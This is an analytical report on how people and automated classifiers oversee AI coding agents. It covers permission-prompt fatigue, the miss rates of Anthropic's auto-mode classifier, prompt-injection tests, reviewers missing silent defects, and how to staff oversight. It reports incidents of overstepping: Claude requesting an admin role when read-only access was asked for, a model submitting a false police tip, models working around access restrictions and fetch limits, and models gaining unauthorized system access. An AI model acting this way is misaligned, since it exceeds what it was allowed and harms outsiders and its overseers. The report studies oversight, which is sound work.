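The ways users avoided the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands (text commands to the operating system) run without a prompt. Five percent allowed every such command. Another 43 percent allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing, because a script can also delete files or send data. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode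 that skips permission checks.

As people gained experience, they also gave agents more freedom. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

However, more experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic concluded that users had shifted from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary.

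This is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. A turn without approval prompts can also contain many more actions, so people who interrupt a larger share of turns may still stop a smaller share of actions.

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or correct it (32 percent), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). In the survey of 203 coding-agent users described earlier, misunderstood tasks were also a more common reason to intervene than dangerous commands. People who interrupt are evidently following the direction of the work, but that is weak evidence that they would notice one dangerous command. With automatic approval, the command may already have run by the time they react.

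The longest turns were also taking longer to watch. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1 percent rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Claude's own pauses provided some oversight. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it, though not necessarily at the right moments.

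Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests, and 34 percent said they paid less attention to them than they used to. Forty-eight percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved them by default. But 77 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do, approving harmless requests without reading them does little harm. To test whether they do, researchers need to show people a dangerous command and see how they respond.

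### The automatic alternative

Anthropic developed auto mode to replace most of the approval prompts. A classifier, itself a language model, allows or blocks each action that could do real damage, while routine actions such as reading files go ahead without it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

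The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. For example, when an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and the classifier blocked the action.

The second stage reduces false alarms but increases misses. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent. On 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 percent. With so few cases, the true two-stage rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier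 had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior, and they worked in a staged environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command itself never ran, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands.

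The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 percent) and the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
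| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a person and the classifier had both checked each command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent. Adding the person would have raised the classifier's catch rate by less than one percentage point. People caught 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed, which suggests that some commands were hard for both to catch.

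People caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like the vigilance decrement, but it may partly reflect who reached the later prompts. Testers who clicked quickly would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, and they may have been less careful from the start.

The experiment avoids a weakness of the older laboratory studies because each tester saw only one dangerous command, without warning, among many ordinary ones. Most testers approved it, although they had the authority to refuse and all the time they needed, so the permission prompts provided oversight mostly in name.

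The result applies to people clicking through prompts out of habit. Testers with no stake in a project may approve commands that they would question on their own computers, but these testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. The experiment did not test careful experts who were looking for dangerous commands, and they could do far better than 13.6 percent. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command.

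Anthropic sells Claude Code and was about to change its default settings when it published these results, so outside replication would be valuable. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's article of the same name, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) agreed that constant approval requests do not produce safe behavior. Willison also pointed out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to malicious instructions.

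Yan's experiment, also from August 2026, found that people can do much better. In one part, 34 people who did not work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day and approved or refused each of its 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and people blocked an average of 59.6 percent of those seven.

Yan's participants had an easier job because the prompts described each action in everyday language, all the decisions took less than two and a half minutes in total on average, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Participants also distinguished between minor and serious oversteps. Eighty-eight percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 percent let it post publicly that the user was traveling. Still, 35 percent let it permanently delete an old timesheet nobody had asked it to touch. The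 gap between the catch rates of 13.6 and 59.6 percent suggests that the rate depends heavily on how readable the prompts are, how many there are and how often something is wrong.

### Why people reject plans more often than actions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39 percent of these plans but only 3 percent of individual actions. Anthropic treats the difference as a sign that people review plans more carefully.

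There is a good case for asking users to approve a plan. They see it once, in ordinary language, while they are still thinking about the task, whereas permission prompts appear repeatedly and often show code. People also seem to like a moderate number of checks. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a 48-person experiment, found that 81 percent of participants preferred confirming an agent's work at intermediate points to confirming it only at the end, and that the intermediate checks shortened tasks by about 14 percent.

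But users might reject more plans even if they read them no more carefully, because a plan contains many decisions. Suppose a user objects to 3 percent of individual decisions and a plan contains 16 of them. The chance of at least one objection is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 0.39,

the same as the actual rejection rate for plans. The number 16 is chosen to make the point, and real objections are not independent, but the calculation shows that the two percentages are not directly comparable.

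Rejecting a plan can also mean something different from rejecting a command. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes planning as work that developers and agents do together to establish common ground. A user who sends back a plan may simply prefer another approach, and loses little because the work has not begun. Refusing a command halfway through can delay the whole task. Once the user has corrected the plan, the commands that follow are more likely to be acceptable.

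All of these explanations probably contribute. To separate attention from the other explanations, researchers could place a known dangerous step in some plans and count how many people object to it. Anthropic's 39 percent is the share of all plans that users rejected, so it doesn't measure how many of the bad plans they caught.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command. For example, a plan to "remove the old test files" may be sensible, but the command may name the wrong folder. Plan approval is therefore better suited to catching a wrong approach than a wrong command.

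A prompt for a single command has the opposite limitation. A user who dislikes the whole approach can refuse only the next step, and the agent may then try another route to the same end. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people distinguish between refusing a step and refusing the whole approach.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for. Auto mode had the lower rate at every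 severity level Anthropic tested.

This evidence from real work supports the experiment, but nobody randomly assigned the sessions to either mode. Some users choose manual approval because a task is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about three companies that use auto mode, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of it when working on production systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual approval works just as well as auto mode. The bias could run the other way if people use auto mode for longer and more ambitious tasks.

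The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. Anthropic did not publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode, so the 6.3 and 2.4 percent cannot show how often either mode leads to harm. If, for example, the safety systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, a million manual sessions would include 1,000 flagged sessions, 63 of them with serious harm. A million auto mode sessions would include 3,000 flagged sessions, 72 of them with serious harm. Auto mode would then have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage.

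### How often the classifier fails

The classifier's measured miss rate depends on the attacks used to test it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, tested it with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. The stronger version caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, including ones that Anthropic had never seen, but missed about 2 percent of those it had caught before.

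Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against the newest models with permission checks off, so the low success rate is due mostly to the models rather than the classifier.

Independent researchers have found much higher failure rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81 percent of unsafe actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 14.8 percent of tasks on one benchmark ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7 percent with no approval step. On a second benchmark, the rates were 62.7 percent with auto mode and 71.6 percent without an approval step.

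These results are compatible with Anthropic's. Ji and colleagues designed their tasks as a stress test, ran it before Anthropic's later improvements, and warned against comparing their figure with the 17 percent that Anthropic measured on real actions. The benchmark study used an OpenAI model as the classifier instead of Anthropic's own. But ambiguous requests are common in ordinary work, and an organization whose staff often give vague instructions should not count on an 89 percent catch rate.

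### When the classifier hands control back

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. From version 2.1.283, it is the built-in default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

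When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if no user is present. These limits keep an agent from repeatedly attempting actions that the classifier flags as dangerous. Because they allow for some blocks, a false alarm normally leads to one retry instead of ending the task.

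The classifier is designed to block some agent actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside party, even if the user approves them. A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

People do not always stop a risky action that is handed to them. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the assistant's actions first and passed all seven unauthorized ones to the user. The 44 people in this group approved 46 percent of these actions. The prompts used the same neutral wording as before, so a user who takes over after three blocks in Claude Code may be more suspicious than the participants were. But that user also has to work out what the agent was trying to do, perhaps after a long time without looking at it.

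Setting rules in advance did not solve the problem either. Yan had a third group of 35 people choose "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unauthorized actions that the assistant asked about. This group blocked fewer unauthorized actions than the people who reviewed every action one at a time. Yan recruited some of its members separately, so the comparison was not fully randomized.

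Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production systems. An 11 percent miss rate may be acceptable for commands that are easy to undo, but not for one that could erase a company's customer records. A person may also have information that the classifier lacks, such as which server customers are using.

Following this advice to switch to manual approval helps only if the reviewer reads and understands each command. The average tester in Anthropic's experiment was much less careful, catching just 5 percent of dangerous commands after seeing 50 prompts. The Gusto engineer checks every action by hand, but only for the most sensitive work. A reviewer is more likely to stay attentive when manual approval is limited to short periods and a few important commands than when it is required for everything all day.

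## People reviewing AI work and supervising several agents, 2025–2026

When software approves most of an agent's actions, the user's main remaining job is to check the finished work. That work can contain silent defects, which trigger no alarm and pass the visible tests, so nothing prompts the reviewer to look more closely.

### An experiment with planted defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people catch such defects. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct function, one that failed the automatic checks, and one with a silent defect. A failed check came with a comment that pointed out the problem.

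The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Participants moved on when the checks passed and they were satisfied.

One function was supposed to total each member's bill from charges, refunds and cancellations, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the code on a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 people fixed this defect. Another function was supposed to merge overlapping classes in a timetable, but the agent's code also merged classes that followed one another without overlapping. Only 1 of 12 people fixed this second defect.

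Participants resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28 percent) and 18 of 35 in the second (51 percent). Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had performed, and one participant said the result "made me think there might be a trap in the questions." This warning probably raised the second figure, although practice may have helped too.

Both rates are well above the 13.6 percent of dangerous commands that testers blocked in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment. But a third of the tasks in this study contained a silent defect, and the participants had no other work to attend to.

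### Where the checking broke down

In most tasks with a silent defect, participants went beyond the required check, but many checked the wrong thing.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Contained a silent defect | 71 |
| The person did an extra check | 65 |
| The extra check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The person recognized the defect | 30 |
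| The person fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. The most common reason they missed a defect was that their checks were too generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In five tasks, participants produced output that showed the defect but misread it. In the second round, they did extra checks about as often as in the first, but more of those checks led them to recognize the defect.

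The participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded, so a manager could not identify bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they were. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect (79 percent), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed it.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with their own usual rating. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, in the task where they caught the defect.

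People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code, so five more minutes of reading would not necessarily have caught the missed defects. People who resolved a defect also spent 62 percent of the time not typing, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it. They may have been reading and thinking, which would make keystrokes a bad measure of oversight.

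More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. The exact figures are uncertain because participants rated their own skill, and there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not detectably better at finding the agent's mistakes.

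A visible failure may briefly make people more attentive. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 (9 percent) when one correct task came in between. This would fit the older research on complacency if a single success were enough to restore people's trust.

However, the second group had only six people. Across the whole experiment, participants caught 39 percent of silent defects before a visible failure and 40 percent after one, so any benefit did not appear in the overall results. The 40 percent figure also implies one more resolved defect than the two groups' totals add up to. If that defect belongs in the smaller group, the 9 percent figure rises to 18 percent.

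The tasks were also short and had no real consequences. One participant said they "felt low stakes" and did not seem worth more effort. Professionals working on their own product might check more carefully, and their tests might be better. But they would have far more code to read, much of it interacting with other code.

### How developers oversee agents at work

Researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They identified four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the result.

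The developers differed most in how they set limits. Some maintained detailed instruction files and lists of things the agent must never delete, while others used the default settings. When planning, the developers divided work into small pieces they could test separately. This also made the changes easier to review, because each piece affected fewer files.

The developers rarely monitored agents as they ran, and most read the agent's reasoning only when something seemed wrong. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that an agent did not recover after a correction, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

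Most of the discussion was about review. The developers found the agent's code harder to understand than their own, and there was a lot of it. Each time they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

They saved time with four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
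- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was unfamiliar.

The second shortcut fails whenever a defect is silent. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured every requirement. That is logically sound, but people would then have to find the gaps in the tests, and many of Dissanayake's participants failed to do that.

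The fourth shortcut leaves the reviewer least able to judge the agent's work where the agent has the most freedom. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit." Another gave the same request to two agents and was reassured when they agreed. Such agreement is useful evidence if the agents make different mistakes, but less useful if they share a weakness.

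Some of the variation in effort was sensible. One developer read and approved every line in larger systems because colleagues' decisions depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration.

The interviews show which habits exist but not how common they are or how many errors they let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, and all used agents regularly. They mostly delegated small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to monitor the agents. They would have more reason to watch an agent that runs for hours, but doing so would also be more tedious.

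### Displays that made people faster and surer

If reviewers miss errors because the record of an agent's work is long and confusing, a better display should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people each. Participants worked at a large technology company and reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

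In the first study, people ran three tasks at once using the ordinary display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three people noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

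The second study compared three kinds of summary. People identified 39 percent of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 percent when they saw a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. Still, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, which resembles the developers' habit of judging the work by the plan.

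In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record and compared this new display with the ordinary one. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
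| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The first two rows are calculated from the study's published percentages and averages. They show that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from people rejecting fewer correct answers by mistake. The new display did not increase the share of errors people caught. It cut the time they needed to find an error by 15 percent, but made them more confident when they missed one.

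One possible reason is that the checklists showed a green check mark beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the report was wrong. The researchers made the checklists by hand from the agent's own account. A checklist based on independent evidence might work better. The study also had too few participants to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy.

### Mistakes found months later

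These reviewers at least looked at the work soon after the agent finished. When an organization runs millions of agents, people may not look at an agent's actions until long afterwards, if at all.

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. It was running an automated test in which it made up tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. The model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

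Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation of how the model came to send the tip. The company had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions." A spam filter unrelated to Anthropic's oversight kept the tip from wasting investigators' time. The police said detecting and reporting the tip took two months, a delay they called "unacceptable."

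Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the model's tool for fetching web pages

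Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact." It described most of them as persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task and works around the obstacle instead of stopping.

More serious incidents had also gone unnoticed. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of its models' actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of transcripts. The company discovered them in August, and they contained the fourth incident, from January.

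Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. It first flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the flagged transcripts. Review on this scale has to be mostly automatic, and people can examine only the small fraction that the software selects.

The search found all four known incidents and no others as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but four incidents are a small test, since a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four 1 time in 16. When Claude reviews Claude's actions, the reviewer may also share the blind spots of the model it reviews, although a reviewer looking for a specific kind of misconduct can notice things that a model pursuing a goal does not.

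Anthropic eventually found and disclosed these incidents, which another company might not have done. The search may also help prevent repeats. But it came too late to stop the original actions, and the people best able to limit the harm, such as the police who ran the website, were among the last to know. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked reliably. This protects outsiders immediately, even if nobody is watching the agents.

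### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study people controlling several robots estimate fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise at once, from two times:

fan-out = time an agent runs unattended ÷ time needed per intervention + 1.

While one agent runs unattended, the person can attend to others. If each agent runs for 20 minutes between interventions and each intervention takes 5 minutes, the person can attend to four others before the first needs attention again. The person can therefore supervise five agents in total.

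Suppose coding agents run for 20 minutes at a time. The two average task times in Dissanayake's experiment can serve as the lengths of a quick review and a slow one.

| | 5.8-minute review | 10.8-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-out | 20 ÷ 5.8 + 1 = 4.4 | 20 ÷ 10.8 + 1 = 2.9 |
| With 2 more minutes to switch tasks | 20 ÷ 7.8 + 1 = 3.6 | 20 ÷ 12.8 + 1 = 2.6 |

The 20 minutes and the 2 minutes in this example are assumptions. The experiment's times cover whole tasks, including instructing the agent and sometimes repairing its code, not just review. But the shorter time comes from tasks in which people missed the defect. A company that based its staffing on the pace of such reviews would conclude that each person could handle four agents, when careful review might allow only two.

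Switching tasks takes time because the reviewer has to remember what each agent was supposed to do and find out what has happened since. One participant in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues said it was hard to go back to the agent's work "if I don't check it immediately."

The formula also assumes that agents finish at convenient intervals, but two may finish together, and one then has to wait. Suppose a person supervises four agents whose running times average 20 minutes and whose reviews average 5.8 minutes, with both varying randomly as in simple queueing models. Because of this random timing, a finished task waits about five minutes on average, even though the reviewer is busy only about 75 percent of the time.

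A delay in the supervisor's response is harmless if the agent has stopped and its work can wait, but dangerous if the agent has stopped halfway through changing a live system or keeps working in the meantime. An organization that needs quick responses must therefore assign each person fewer agents than the formula allows.

Having too many agents can also affect how people review. Someone who supervises four agents and spends 10.8 minutes on each review needs 43.2 minutes to review all four. If each agent runs for 20 minutes, it then waits about 12 minutes for its review to start. A developer who sees idle agents will be tempted to review faster, and may not notice if rushing makes them miss defects, because Dissanayake's participants were just as confident when they missed defects.

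Corrections further reduce the number of agents a developer can supervise. If an agent needs two rounds of corrections and the developer reviews all the code each time, one task takes three reviews. The agent may also finish each round in only a minute or two, which leaves the developer little time for anything else. With the 45-second turns typical of Claude Code and a one-minute check after each, the fan-out is 1.75, which is not enough for even a second agent.

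Even a correct fan-out measures only how many agents a person can keep working, not how many of their failures the person will catch. The formula counts the interventions people make. A silent defect that nobody investigates takes no time, so a careless supervisor appears able to handle more agents.

### Why one person can support dozens of robotaxis

Driverless taxi companies have much higher ratios. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for about every 43 cars. The number of cars on the road per assistant would be somewhat lower because some cars are charging or parked. Waymo has other staff who deal with collisions and stranded vehicles.

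When a Waymo car has low confidence about what to do, it sends a question to an assistant, such as whether a road is closed. The assistant answers or suggests a route, but the car still steers and brakes by itself and can reject the suggestion. The assistants do not watch 43 video screens. They support the cars more than they oversee them, because a car with high confidence in a wrong decision may never send a question.

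In 2023, Kyle Vogt, then the head of Waymo's rival Cruise, said that its cars received remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At 3 percent, the formula gives a fan-out of 97 ÷ 3 + 1, or about 33 cars per assistant. Cruise had only about half that many cars per assistant, which would leave its assistants free roughly half the time and help them answer quickly.

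Spare capacity of this kind covers ordinary variation, but the average ratio of cars to assistants can still be too high when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for an assistant to confirm. Waymo said that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

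Copies of a coding agent can also fail together, for example when a service they all use stops working. Coding agents are otherwise harder to supervise than robotaxis. An assistant can often resolve a car's request in seconds from a few camera images, while a reviewer may need ten minutes to understand a piece of code. The robotaxi ratios are therefore evidence that one person can handle occasional, well-defined requests from many machines, but not that one developer can review the work of 40 agents.

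### Whether reviewers keep their skills

If programming skill helps people find silent defects, organizations need to know what happens to that skill when agents do most of the programming. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI agents gradually weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train later models on the judgments of people whose oversight has already deteriorated. The best evidence on skill so far comes from one randomized trial of learning and one observational study of experienced doctors.

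Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, reports a trial in which 52 mostly junior programmers worked on short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. A random half had an AI assistant that could explain the library or write the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, on which the group with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill that a reviewer needs most. The group with AI finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

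Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it for explanations or thought through its code typically scored 65 percent or more, while those who mostly had it do the work scored below 40 percent. But the programmers chose their own approach, so the more motivated ones may simply have asked better questions.

The trial is good evidence that people can complete a task with AI and learn less from it. It does not show that they would still know less after months of work, when they might have learned what they missed on the job, much as naval officers trained by computer disc had to learn at sea. The assistant was also a chat program, so the trial did not test handing the whole task to an agent, which might reduce learning further.

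The second study, published by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, looked at 19 experienced doctors who already had the skill. They worked at four Polish centers, where they performed colonoscopies, bowel examinations that look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centers introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious growths on the screen. The doctors then used it in some examinations but not others, depending on the date.

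The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the decline ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suggested that the doctors had come to depend on the highlighting and searched less carefully without it.

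Other changes at the centers could also explain the decline. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the centers introduced AI to 1,382 afterward, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before the introduction. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have searched less carefully.

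Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. A change in habits seems more likely than a loss of ability, and might be easier to reverse. The harm to patients examined without AI would be the same until the doctors readjusted.

Neither study asked people to catch an AI system's mistakes. The argument that lost skill leads to missed failures therefore depends on connecting these results to the difference between beginners and advanced programmers in Dissanayake's experiment, where those two groups totaled only 13 people.

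## How to staff and test human oversight of AI agents

An organization that runs many AI agents must decide how many people should oversee them without waiting for better studies of skill loss. The naval record suggests six requirements the organization could adopt now. Some apply to software almost unchanged, but others depend on features of ships that agents lack.

### Count all the oversight work

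The Navy set its crew requirements too low partly because it left out some work, such as guarding the ship in port. A company overseeing AI agents makes the same mistake if it counts only the time people spend reviewing finished tasks and leaves out the time they spend investigating alarms, undoing damage and rechecking corrected work.

Suppose a team's agents finish 200 tasks a week. The times below are assumptions.

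| Work | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| First review of 200 tasks, 10 minutes each | 33 |
| Second review of 60 corrected tasks, 10 minutes each | 10 |
| Four investigations, 3 hours each | 12 |
| One repair | 8 |
| Total | 63 |

A company that counts only first reviews and assumes a 40-hour week will assign one person. If meetings, leave and training reduce the productive week to 30 hours, the whole job takes 2.1 people.

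The comparison with ships holds well here because both calculations divide hours of work by hours available. But the work changes faster with agents. A new model may run for longer or make different mistakes, so the company has to repeat the calculation every few months. It should also finish the calculation before setting the budget. The Navy lowered its crew requirement to match the positions it already funded, which hid the shortage.

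### Keep people free for emergencies

The Fitzgerald needed far more people after its collision than it needed to sail. Agents can cause a similar surge in work if many of them fail in the same way. Suppose a faulty instruction leads 30 agents to each make one bad change, and each change takes two hours to trace and undo. The work would take one person seven and a half working days, or five people a day and a half.

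This comparison is weaker because a company can usually pause its agents, while water keeps entering a damaged ship. If pausing is safe, the company needs fewer spare people than a warship, but it still needs someone to replace leaked passwords, restore records and warn customers. The comparison is closest for agents that run a service that cannot stop for a day, such as a payment system.

The spare people can do other work until they are needed, as the Yorktown's flex teams did, but they must know the system. The base's firefighters were of limited help on the Bonhomme Richard partly because they did not know the ship.

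### Show who or what is in control

The crews of the McCain and the Manawanui lost control of their ships because they did not know which station or mode was controlling the steering. A person overseeing agents needs to see which agents are running, what each may do without approval, and whether any are still running after a stop command.

A similar mode error could happen in Claude Code. Many users have written rules that let any Python script run without a prompt. Claude Code suspends these rules in auto mode but applies them again when the user switches to another mode. An engineer who leaves auto mode to check every command on a production system may therefore miss some of the most powerful ones. A display could prevent this by listing the kinds of commands that will run without approval.

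The human error is the same in both cases, but the remedy suits AI agents less well than ships. A ship's steering and engines are all aboard, while an agent may start other agents or leave a program running on a distant server, so a single display may not show everything the agent has started.

### Preserve hands-on skill

Officers who trained on computer discs had to learn to drive a ship after they joined one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee agents regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. Working without AI one day a month would take about 5 percent of a person's working time.

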